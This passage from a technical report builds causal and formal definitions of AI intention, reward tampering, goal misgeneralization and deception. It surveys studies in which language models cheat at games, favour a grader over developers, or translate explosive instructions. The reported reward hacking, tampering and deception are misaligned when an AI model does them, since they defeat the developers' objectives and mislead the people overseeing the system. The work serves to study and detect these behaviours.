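For the same reason, the observer can never rule out a treatment from this assumption alone, however large $\alpha$ is. An AI whose proxy was healthy for every patient would satisfy the assumption perfectly and have no preference between treatments. To make predictions, the observer also needs the proxy to be usually unhealthy when the measured outcome is unhealthy. If that also held with probability 0.9, the smallest gap for treatment 1 in this example would be 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.2) − 1 = −0.46. In the version where 90 percent of patients had $Z = 1$ without the drug, the smallest gap would be 0.9 × 1.5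 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could rule out treatment 0 without knowing the AI's exact goal.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how strong the assumption is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says it covers only proxies that stay correlated with the true utility under shifts. Bellot and colleagues write that they don't need to know the relationship after the shift. The medical calculation supports their claim, since it uses the correlation only for patients whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change and allows any relationship for the rest.

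### Competence, correct feedback and the choice of shifts

The definitions set different standards for competence, and none of them is fully formal. The causal definition requires the agent to be optimal for some other utility $\tilde U$ in the new conditions. Taken literally, every policy meets this requirement, because every policy is optimal for a utility that gives the same score to everything. Even the agent that got stuck when researchers flipped its view would count as pursuing that utility. The definition therefore needs to restrict the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues use a prior over reward functions. Shah and colleagues look for a "non-trivial task" that the model does almost perfectly, and they call their definition of capability provisional.

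"Correct feedback" is clear enough in CoinRun, where the game rewards the agent for getting the coin wherever it is. But suppose the programmers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, thinking this was equivalent. Every training reward would have been the same, and the trained policy could have been too. We would then blame the reward function, because the agent would earn full reward in the test levels for doing the wrong thing. The two diagnoses differ because the two reward functions give different rewards in situations that never came up in training.

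When people provide the feedback, there may be no written function to consult. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The engineer labels all the training code correctly but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. The agent might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and either would score perfectly in training. An agent that predicts the engineer has misgeneralized if the objective is the truth, but if the objective is the engineer's verdict, the agent has learned it correctly and the objective itself is wrong.

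The modeller also chooses which shifts to consider. The causal definition allows any intervention on the environment, and there is usually some conceivable intervention that separates a proxy from the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider only changes in how often each of a fixed set of levels occurs. Richens and Everitt note that some changes, such as adding new variables to the environment, are not naturally interventions.

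In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the environment's rules never change. An agent gets reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. It learns continually, with no separate test phase. At first it is so clumsy that chopping faster always increases its reward, so it would improve in the same way whether its goal were to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. Once it becomes skilful, it cuts down nearly all the trees and gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to hold back. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization caused by a shift, which here came from the agent's own progress. A diagram that represents shifts as changed mechanisms cannot represent this one unless the modeller counts the agent's own earlier decision rule as part of the environment.

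## Testing whether an agent exploited its reward on purpose

A robot that overwrites its reward program may have wanted the extra reward, or it may have damaged the program while pursuing something else. We can't tell which from a control incentive, because it describes what matters to an optimal agent's utility, not why a particular agent acted as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same structural causal influence models to define intention in terms of the agent's reasons for acting.

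### One outcome, several reasons, random settings

The first version of the definition covers a single outcome. An agent intended its action to cause that outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Say the payment is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 3, so burning it gains him 7 and leaving it alone gains him 0. If the insurer were going to pay even without a fire, leaving the garage alone would gain him 10 and he would not burn it, so he intended to collect the insurance. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car, leaving the garage alone would still gain him 0 and he would still burn it, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

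An agent can foresee an outcome without intending it, as Bob did when he knew that the fire would reach the car. Some legal definitions add "indirect intent", which covers almost certain side effects. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off first, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were going to happen anyway.

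Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In an old example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own causal model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

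The first version fails when an agent has several reasons and no single one is enough. Suppose Alice donates to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating gains her 7. If she could get one of the benefits without donating, she would gain only 4, but with two she would gain 8. The second version therefore counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would make the alternative action at least as good if the agent got them anyway, and that would no longer do so if any of them were removed. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intended all three. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, but any set that includes the newsletter works equally well without it, so she did not intend that.

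The third version accounts for chance. A spy sends enemy submarines false directions to lead them into a minefield, but sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it then heads into the minefield, the spy gets the desired outcome without causing it. Ward and colleagues therefore define intention for a particular setting, which gives every noise variable in the model a value. The sets of settings, like the set of outcomes, must contain nothing unnecessary.

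### The formal condition

Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent chose and $\hat\pi$ an alternative from a reference set, which lists the policies the agent could have followed instead. Let $\mathbf{Y}$ be a set of variables, and for each variable $Y$ in it, let $\mathbf{w}^Y$ be a set of settings. The notation $\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}$ means that in the settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$, each $Y$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$, while in all other settings it behaves normally. The agent intentionally caused the outcome of a variable $O$ in setting $\mathbf{e}$ if some $\mathbf{Y}$ contains $O$, the settings $\mathbf{w}^O$ include $\mathbf{e}$, and

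$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}\Big]$$

with no smaller choice of $\mathbf{Y}$ or of any $\mathbf{w}^Y$ satisfying the inequality. The left side is the expected utility of the chosen policy. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative once the intended outcomes come for free.

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender whose user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. The recommender observes the user's preference and can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their taste, and the recommender gets a utility of 1 if they watch.

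| Policy | Comedy fan | Drama fan | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match the user's taste | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the recommender always shows addictive content, and the alternative is to always show comedy. If drama fans were certain to watch under the alternative, it would also be worth 1, so the recommender intended drama fans to watch. Comedy fans watch under both policies, so the test doesn't need to include them. If the alternative is to always show drama, the same reasoning shows that the recommender intended comedy fans to watch. A reference set with both alternatives therefore makes watching intentional for every user.

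If the only alternative is to match the user's taste, the two policies are equally good before we guarantee any outcome, so the definition finds no intended outcome. The recommender's utility doesn't explain why it chose addictive content over helpful content. The definition therefore finds that the recommender intends users to watch only if we compare its policy with a worse one.

### What the definition repairs

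Ward and colleagues built on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under that definition, an agent intends to affect a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good as the chosen one once the variable was fixed at the value the chosen action would have given it. Again, the set of variables must contain nothing superfluous. The agent intends to bring about a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, considers the value possible, and no other possible value has higher expected utility.

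The second step causes problems when luck produces the best outcome. Suppose the recommender's users normally watch for one hour or not at all, but sometimes fall asleep with the app running and log three hours. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, but it does affect viewing time. Three hours is the best possible value, so by the older definition the recommender intends users to watch for three hours, not one. Ward and colleagues' definition reverses both conclusions because sleeping users would have logged three hours under any policy. It excludes those settings, leaving only the hour of viewing that the recommender caused.

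Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their second step sounds odd when chance plays a large part. They suggest that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the jackpot rather than intends to.

Both definitions need a reference set of alternatives, and the choice of alternatives can change which results count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays \$1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and pleases his parents.

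Both definitions also depend on which variables the model contains. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each, and studying is worth −1, so studying yields 19. Not studying yields 20 if the grades are guaranteed, because the job follows from them, but only 10 if just the job is guaranteed. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying at least as good as studying, so the student does not count as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that makes grades valuable. The student then intends to get the job as well, because not studying is as good as studying only if both the job and the accomplishment are guaranteed. The newer definition also excludes superfluous outcomes, so it needs the same fix.

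### Intention and incentive

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. Roughly, an event is an actual cause if it happened and the outcome would not have happened without it, possibly with some other facts held as they were. The proof uses the rule against superfluous settings: if the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing, so that setting could not have been in the smallest set.

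An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome that it believes it cannot influence. This definition gives an awkward result for tampering. If an agent is certain that another program will overwrite the reward function whenever the agent doesn't, the agent does not intend the function to be overwritten.

Two further theorems give a graphical test for intent. The first shows that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome of $O$, the graph has a directed path from the decision through $O$ to a utility node. The second shows that for any graph with such a path, some choice of functions, probabilities and policy makes the outcome intentional. A control incentive requires the same kind of path, so removing all such paths rules out both the incentive and the intent.

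Control incentives and intentions still differ once numbers are added to the graph. A control incentive concerns a variable and must hold for every optimal policy, whereas an intention belongs to one policy, which need not be optimal, and concerns a particular outcome in a given setting, compared with a given alternative.

The earlier recommender that could polarise its users had a control incentive on their opinions but did not intend to change them. Balanced posts earned 5 clicks from moderate users and 3 from extreme ones, while polarising posts earned 4 and 8. The test for intention compares the two kinds of post when the user is guaranteed to become extreme either way. Balanced posts then earn only 3 clicks, against 8 for polarising posts, so guaranteeing extreme opinions does not make balanced posts as good a choice. Guaranteeing the clicks does, with no guarantee about opinions, so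 the recommender intended only the clicks.

That verdict seems wrong, and it depends on a variable missing from the diagram. The posts both change the user and appeal to the changed user. If we add a separate node for the tone of what the user sees, guaranteeing a polarising tone alone gives 4 clicks, guaranteeing extreme opinions alone gives 3, and guaranteeing both gives 8. Both are then necessary, so the recommender intended both, which the test misses without the extra node.

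### Did the agent mean to change its reward rule?

The same method applies to the gridworld with rocks and diamonds. Suppose there is one diamond and three rocks, the reward function is correct at first, and stepping on a tile flips the reward for rocks from $-1$ to $+1$. Three agents step on the tile for different reasons:

- The first agent flips the parameter and pushes everything into the goal area, for an observed reward of 4. Without the tile, the same arrangement would score $-2$.
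- The second finds the rocks stuck. It crosses the tile because the shortest way to the diamond runs over it, and gets a reward of 1. A detour would cost 0.2.
- Training left the third agent with a goal of its own, which is to stand on that tile. It values this at 1 and cares about nothing else, including reward.

The obvious test is to guarantee the agent the high observed reward even if it takes another action, then ask whether it would still have a reason to alter the reward rule. A second test instead guarantees that the rule is altered even if the agent takes another action. The table gives the value of staying off the tile for each agent.

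| Agent | Value of its own policy | Staying off the tile | The same, with high reward guaranteed | The same, with the rule change guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants the rule changed | 4 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Takes a short cut | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wants the tile | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a high reward guaranteed, the first two agents have no reason to step on the tile, so they, unlike the third, acted for the reward. But this test cannot separate deliberate tampering from an accident, because both the tamperer and the agent taking a short cut wanted reward. The second test, in which the rule changes whatever the agent does, can separate them. The first agent could then stay off the tile and still get 4, so it intended the change. The second would still prefer the short cut, so for that agent the change was a side effect.

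The test shows only that the rule change was not a reason for acting. The agent may still have fully expected it as a side effect, and an agent that knowingly changes its reward function to save a few steps is hardly safe. But the remedy differs, because a shorter detour would keep this agent off the tile and would make no difference to one that steps on it in order to change the rule.

The choice of alternative matters here too. Suppose we compare the tamperer with a policy that delivers only the diamond. Guaranteeing the rule change alone then gives a reward of 1, which is not enough. Guaranteeing the rocks' positions alone is not enough either, but guaranteeing both gives 4, so the tamperer intended both. The second version of the definition gives the right answer here, where the first would fail.

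In the case where a programmer typed $+1$ for rocks by mistake, an agent that collects 4 while avoiding the tile that would correct the mistake is gaming the reward function. The agent intended the rule to stay wrong if the alternative was to step on the tile, but not if every alternative also avoided it. An agent that does its task properly to get reward also intends its observed reward to be high, so that intention alone is not evidence of gaming.

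### Inferring intention from behaviour

Applying the formal condition requires knowing the agent's utility and its model of the world. Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs neither. They represent the agent as a function $\Gamma$ that returns a policy for each intervention on the environment $\mathcal{M}$. The agent behaviourally intended an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome:

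$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}})$$

The same rules about superfluous outcomes and settings apply. This definition provably agrees with the subjective one if the agent is optimal under every intervention and chooses its policy over the alternative only when that policy is strictly better.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If the rule change in the gridworld is guaranteed, the tamperer gets 4 whether or not it steps on the tile. If it breaks the tie by stepping on the tile as before, the behavioural test will fail to detect its intention. An experimenter can avoid this by adding a small penalty for stepping on the tile.

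The behavioural version can be applied to the CoinRun agents that learned to run to the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained only with coins at the end, it didn't adapt and still ran to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end in the same situation, so they did intend to get it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check every set of outcomes that includes the coin. Strictly, the experiment shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, which fits the finding that even the first kind of agent reached the coin slightly more often than chance.

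The earlier hypothetical agent, which ran past the coin because it expected the reward at the end of the level, intended to get the reward but not the coin. In its own model, other actions would be as good as running past the coin if the reward were guaranteed, but not if the coin were.

It is debatable whether such agents have the beliefs that intention seems to require. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions are rewarded without learning a model of the world. It starts from Antony Duff's legal definition, in which a person intends a result if they want it, believe their act might bring it about and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, and training makes an action more likely if it tends to bring about a rewarded result. But the paper concedes that calling this a belief may stretch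 the word too far. The behavioural definition avoids the question of belief, but it attributes intentions to any system that adapts.

### GPT-4 and the translation problem

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by editing its prompts. Their results are old and come from a few demonstrations, but they show how the method works and where it fails.

In the first, a user thinks they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Its answer changes once help is certain, so it intended its first answer to get the user help.

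In the second, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana but kept going if the user mentioned an apple, so "apple" was not an intended outcome. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first worked towards "monkey" and then moved on, as we would expect if it intended the intermediate step.

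In the third, a user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 provided it. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and naming the explosive shifted its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence not only guaranteed an outcome but also changed what the model believed or was aiming at, so the changed answer is not evidence of what the model originally intended.

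*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the method into multiple-choice tests for GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models of that time. A typical question asks what to do about a headache, and the edited version adds that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model scores if it chooses a helpful answer to the original question and a different helpful answer to the edited one. The largest models scored almost perfectly, and the smallest did worst.

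Another set of questions tested whether models intended unethical means. In one, the user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to their boss. The model can advise the user either to discuss their ambitions or to spread rumours about the boss. The edited version drops the condition that only the boss's job is suitable. A model counted as intending the unethical means if it chose the rumours only when they were needed. None of the models did this consistently. GPT-4 wrote the questions, so its own scores are somewhat circular.

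### Later tests of why models cheat

More recent studies have examined whether language models exploit flaws on purpose, though few use the formal definition. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that the cheating is deliberate, based on two observations. In their written reasoning, models sometimes acknowledge the rules and dismiss the legitimate options, and a model that cheats once in an episode almost always cheats again. The repetition is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from a habit learned in training. Distinguishing habit from intention requires changing the situation and seeing whether the cheating stops.

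Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues (2026) came close to running such a test in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*. They had three models from 2025, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, play tic-tac-toe on a larger board against an opponent they could not realistically beat. A model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. It could cheat by tampering with the game, or buy a hint showing the best move. The models first played a practice game, which showed them how strong the opponent was, so that differences in cheating would not simply reflect different guesses about the difficulty.

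The hint offers another way to reach the same outcome, roughly as the definition requires, and the researchers could vary the penalty for using it. All three models used hints more and cheated less when the penalty was small, and the same pattern appeared in chess. When a hint deducted 11 points, so that winning with one was no better than losing, they almost never used it. Weaker models such as o3-mini often used it anyway, which makes their choices harder to explain by any goal.

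These results suggest that the models cheated partly to win points. But a model that cared only about points and expected cheating to work would have cheated no matter how many points it lost by taking other actions, because cheating lost it none. Something must also have discouraged cheating, perhaps concern about the rules or the risk of failure. Kroiz and colleagues say that they have not established the models' motives. They also found that o3 cheated more after it had tried and failed to read the opponent's code, even though it had learned nothing useful from the attempt.

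In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the reward by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model's work favors one style of code and the company's leadership favors another. The other set swaps these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its grader favors, the model gives more weight to the grader than to the leadership. The conflict matters because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume that everyone shares it.

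Successive snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training increasingly sided with the grader. The late snapshot's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit its rewards. This version had a gap of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original model.

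This is evidence that reward was among the models' reasons. It does not show whether they pursued reward for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define "reward-seeking" to cover both. The intention test suggests separating the two by guaranteeing that developers won't modify the model whatever it scores, then checking whether it still follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model can exploit a reward without seeking it. For example, a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" may do so without considering what the grader rewards.

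All these methods rely on edits that change only one thing, and the translation case shows how easily an edit can change more. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with claims about what a model believed. The claim that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have held back. They found that tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of how it would respond to an edited prompt, compared with reading the transcript alone. They recommend checking such claims by intervention where possible, but say that a clean intervention is often hard to design.

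### Deception between agents

An agent judged by a human may get its reward by misleading that human. To model this, we need more than one agent, as in the structural causal games of Hammond and colleagues. A 2023 definition of deception by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli uses such games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a proposition if

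1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
2. $T$ has a false belief about the proposition, and
3. $S$ does not believe the proposition.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

In their example, $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only $S$ knows which. $S$ chooses whether to defend or retreat. $T$ sees that choice and decides whether to attack, and does best by attacking only if $S$ is weak. $S$ gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, $S$ always defends and $T$ attacks only if $S$ retreats.

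Suppose $S$ is weak. Defending earns it 2, while honestly retreating would provoke an attack and earn it 1. If $T$ were certain not to attack, retreating would earn 3 and $S$ would prefer to be honest, so $S$ defended with the intention of preventing the attack. $T$ does not attack, just as if it had seen that $S$ was strong, but it would have attacked had it seen that $S$ was weak. $T$ therefore falsely believes that $S$ is strong. $S$ defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural definition it has no belief about its type, which satisfies the third condition. $S$ has therefore deceived $T$.

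The intention condition excludes cases where an agent misleads by accident. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, which may repeat a common misconception only because their training data made it likely. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) keeps the condition but applies it to an algorithm's design, testing whether the algorithm was structured that way in order to cause the outcome. That test would miss a policy that learned to deceive without being designed to.

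Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to prevent deception. The first, a path-specific objective, trains $S$ as if its action could not influence $T$. With this method, $S$ learned to be honest in the example above. But it learned nothing in a second game, where $S$ could earn reward only by giving $T$ information, because the method removes honest influence along with deceptive influence. The second method checks each new policy for deception in every possible setting and rejects those that fail. It produced the best honest policy in both games, but it requires an honest starting policy and a game small enough to check every setting.

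## Drawing objective, reward and learned goal in one diagram

The tampering model has nodes for the intended objective and the implemented reward function, but it assumes that decisions follow an optimal policy. Mechanised graphs add a node for the policy's decision rule, but they have usually had only one node for reward. Joining the two lets us compare all the failures in one place. The combined diagram below is this report's own, though it borrows from earlier papers. In an appendix to their reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues give a partial version, a diagram with the intended and implemented reward functions, the observation function and the agent's beliefs, and a probability distribution for each. Its actions are still ordinary decision nodes, so it cannot show how training shaped the policy.

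### The combined diagram

| Node | What it stands for | Arrows in from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\Theta^*$ | Intended objective | None |
| $\Theta_t$ | Implemented reward function | $\Theta^*$ and, after the first step, $\Theta_{t-1}$, $S_{t-1}$, $A_{t-1}$ |
| $\tilde S$ | Rules of the deployment environment, such as where objects lie | None |
| $S_t$ | State | $\tilde S$, $S_{t-1}$, $A_{t-1}$ |
| $\Theta^O_t$ | How the task-relevant facts relate to the reward input | $\Theta^O_{t-1}$, $S_{t-1}$, $A_{t-1}$ |
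| $O_t$ | Reward input, which the policy also sees | $S_t$, $\Theta^O_t$ |
| $R_t$ | Observed reward | $O_t$, $\Theta_t$ |
| $R^*_t$ | Intended reward | $S_t$, $\Theta^*$ |
| $H$ | Training history: the situations met and the rewards paid | $\Theta_1$ |
| $\tilde A$ | The policy's decision rule | $H$ |
| $A_t$ | Action | $\tilde A$, $O_t$ |

The time steps cover deployment only. The diagram has an arrow from $\Theta_1$ to $H$ on the assumption that the program that issued the rewards in training is still in place when deployment starts.

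A wrong objective is a difference between $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta^*$. Reward function tampering uses the arrow from $A_t$ to $\Theta_{t+1}$, and reward-input tampering uses the arrow from $A_t$ to $\Theta^O_{t+1}$. Goal misgeneralization runs along the path $H \to \tilde A \to A_t \to S_{t+1}$ and depends on there being no arrow from $\tilde S$ to $\tilde A$. The weights are frozen, so a change in the environment can affect the policy's actions only through what the policy observes.

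The node $\tilde A$ holds a rule, such as "fetch whatever lies beside the east wall", rather than a goal, since the same rule can serve many goals. None of the other nodes is a goal either.

### Three places to put a learned goal

One option is to leave the goal implicit in the mechanism node $\tilde A$, as Kenton and colleagues do. We can then ask how the rule would have differed if training had gone differently, without making any claim about the policy's goal. The answer describes what training selected for, which may differ from what the policy learned to pursue.

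Ward and colleagues instead put the goal in a utility node of a second diagram, which represents the world as the agent believes it to be. This lets us ask why the policy acted, including whether it meant to change $\Theta_t$. As in CoinRun, though, different combinations of belief and utility can produce the same behaviour.

The remaining option is a hidden proxy, which Bellot and colleagues call a case of "approximate inner alignment". In the combined diagram, the proxy would be an extra node beside $R_t$ that depends on the state. The policy maximises this proxy, and the observer knows only that the proxy usually agrees with the measured outcome. We can then ask which actions the observer could rule out without knowing the exact goal.

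In the earlier medical example, the 90 percent proxy lowered the smallest possible preference gaps to −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI has the intended goal but its probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1, the smallest possible gaps are −0.55 and −0.88, so slightly wrong beliefs lower them about as much as a slightly wrong goal does.

### Scoring a candidate goal

Given a frozen policy and a guess at its goal, we can measure how well the guess predicts what the policy does. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

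An agent can pursue a goal well or badly, so a candidate utility function $\mathcal{U}$ doesn't predict just one policy. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a set of model policies $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}$, which assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does on $\mathcal{U}$. The score is the accuracy of the best predictor in this set, compared with guessing at random:

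$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the real policy, the sum runs over its decisions, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at each decision.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model policy also moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, so its average log-probability is

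$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$$

Random guessing gets $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

We can extend the example to a frozen policy with two candidate goals. Suppose a mouse always goes right because the cheese was always on the right in training.

| Where the cheese is now | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "be on the right" |
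| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right, as in training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left or right, equally likely | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row gives cheese a positive score even though this mouse never gets any, because the score rises with predictability, and a mouse that always avoids cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a fix that makes the score negative when the policy does worse than chance, which would change the score for cheese to −0.69. Without this fix, the most drastic shift would fail to separate the two goals, while the milder one succeeds.

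A low score is not always evidence that an agent lacks a goal. The researchers tested the measure in a 4-by-10 gridworld where an agent walks to a goal square beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero, as it should. But the score of an optimal policy also fell when they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, because many policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weak evidence of pursuing the goal. The score stayed high when the algorithm could search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, because the policy was heading for the nearest squares of the goal region.

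The score also depends on which variables the candidate goals can include. If they can include the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes. If they leave out the variable the policy pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. Calculating the score also requires running policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

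### How fully language models pursue a given goal

MEG doesn't separate lack of effort from lack of skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low score however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by estimating what a model could have achieved if it had made full use of its abilities:

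$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{random return}}{\text{return at full use of capabilities} - \text{random return}}$$

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The models stacked virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as they liked. Each measurement was off by a random amount, typically about 10 percent of the block's height. To estimate ability, the researchers gave each model the measuring job by itself, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the full task. If random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm, its score is $1.5/2 = 0.75$.

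Three other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. One required only finding the best division, another also required building the towers despite random disruptions, and the last combined everything. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

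Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so long conversations were not the main explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what it could do.

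The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them. But these are old models, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies.

The score measures only how strongly the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score could therefore come from weak pursuit of the given goal or strong pursuit of another. A high score is not conclusive either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well. MacDermott and colleagues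 hope to apply MEG to a network's hidden states for a similar reason.

### Four behaviours in one level

To see what the combined diagram adds, suppose the gridworld with rocks and diamonds also contains glass. The intended reward is 1 for each diamond in the goal area, −1 for each rock and 0 for glass. The programmer wrongly gave glass the same value as diamonds, so the values in $\Theta_1$ are 1 for diamonds, −1 for rocks and 1 for glass. As before, stepping on a certain tile changes the value of rocks to 1.

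Four frozen policies each have time to do one thing. The last one trained in levels without glass, where the diamonds were always beside the east wall. In the new level, two rocks are there instead. The table shows how each policy's final arrangement scores under the intended reward function, the initial one and the one in force at the end.

| Behaviour | Intended reward ($\Theta^*$) | Score under $\Theta_1$ | Observed reward ($\Theta_t$) | Path responsible |
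| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetches two diamonds | 2 | 2 | 2 | $A \to S \to O \to R$ |
| Fetches four pieces of glass | 0 | 4 | 4 | $A \to S \to O \to R$, with $\Theta_1$ wrong about glass |
| Flips the value of rocks, then fetches five | −5 | −5 | 5 | $A \to \Theta \to R$ |
| Fetches the two rocks beside the east wall | −2 | −2 | −2 | $H \to \tilde A \to A \to S$ |

The middle column splits the gap between observed and intended reward into two parts:

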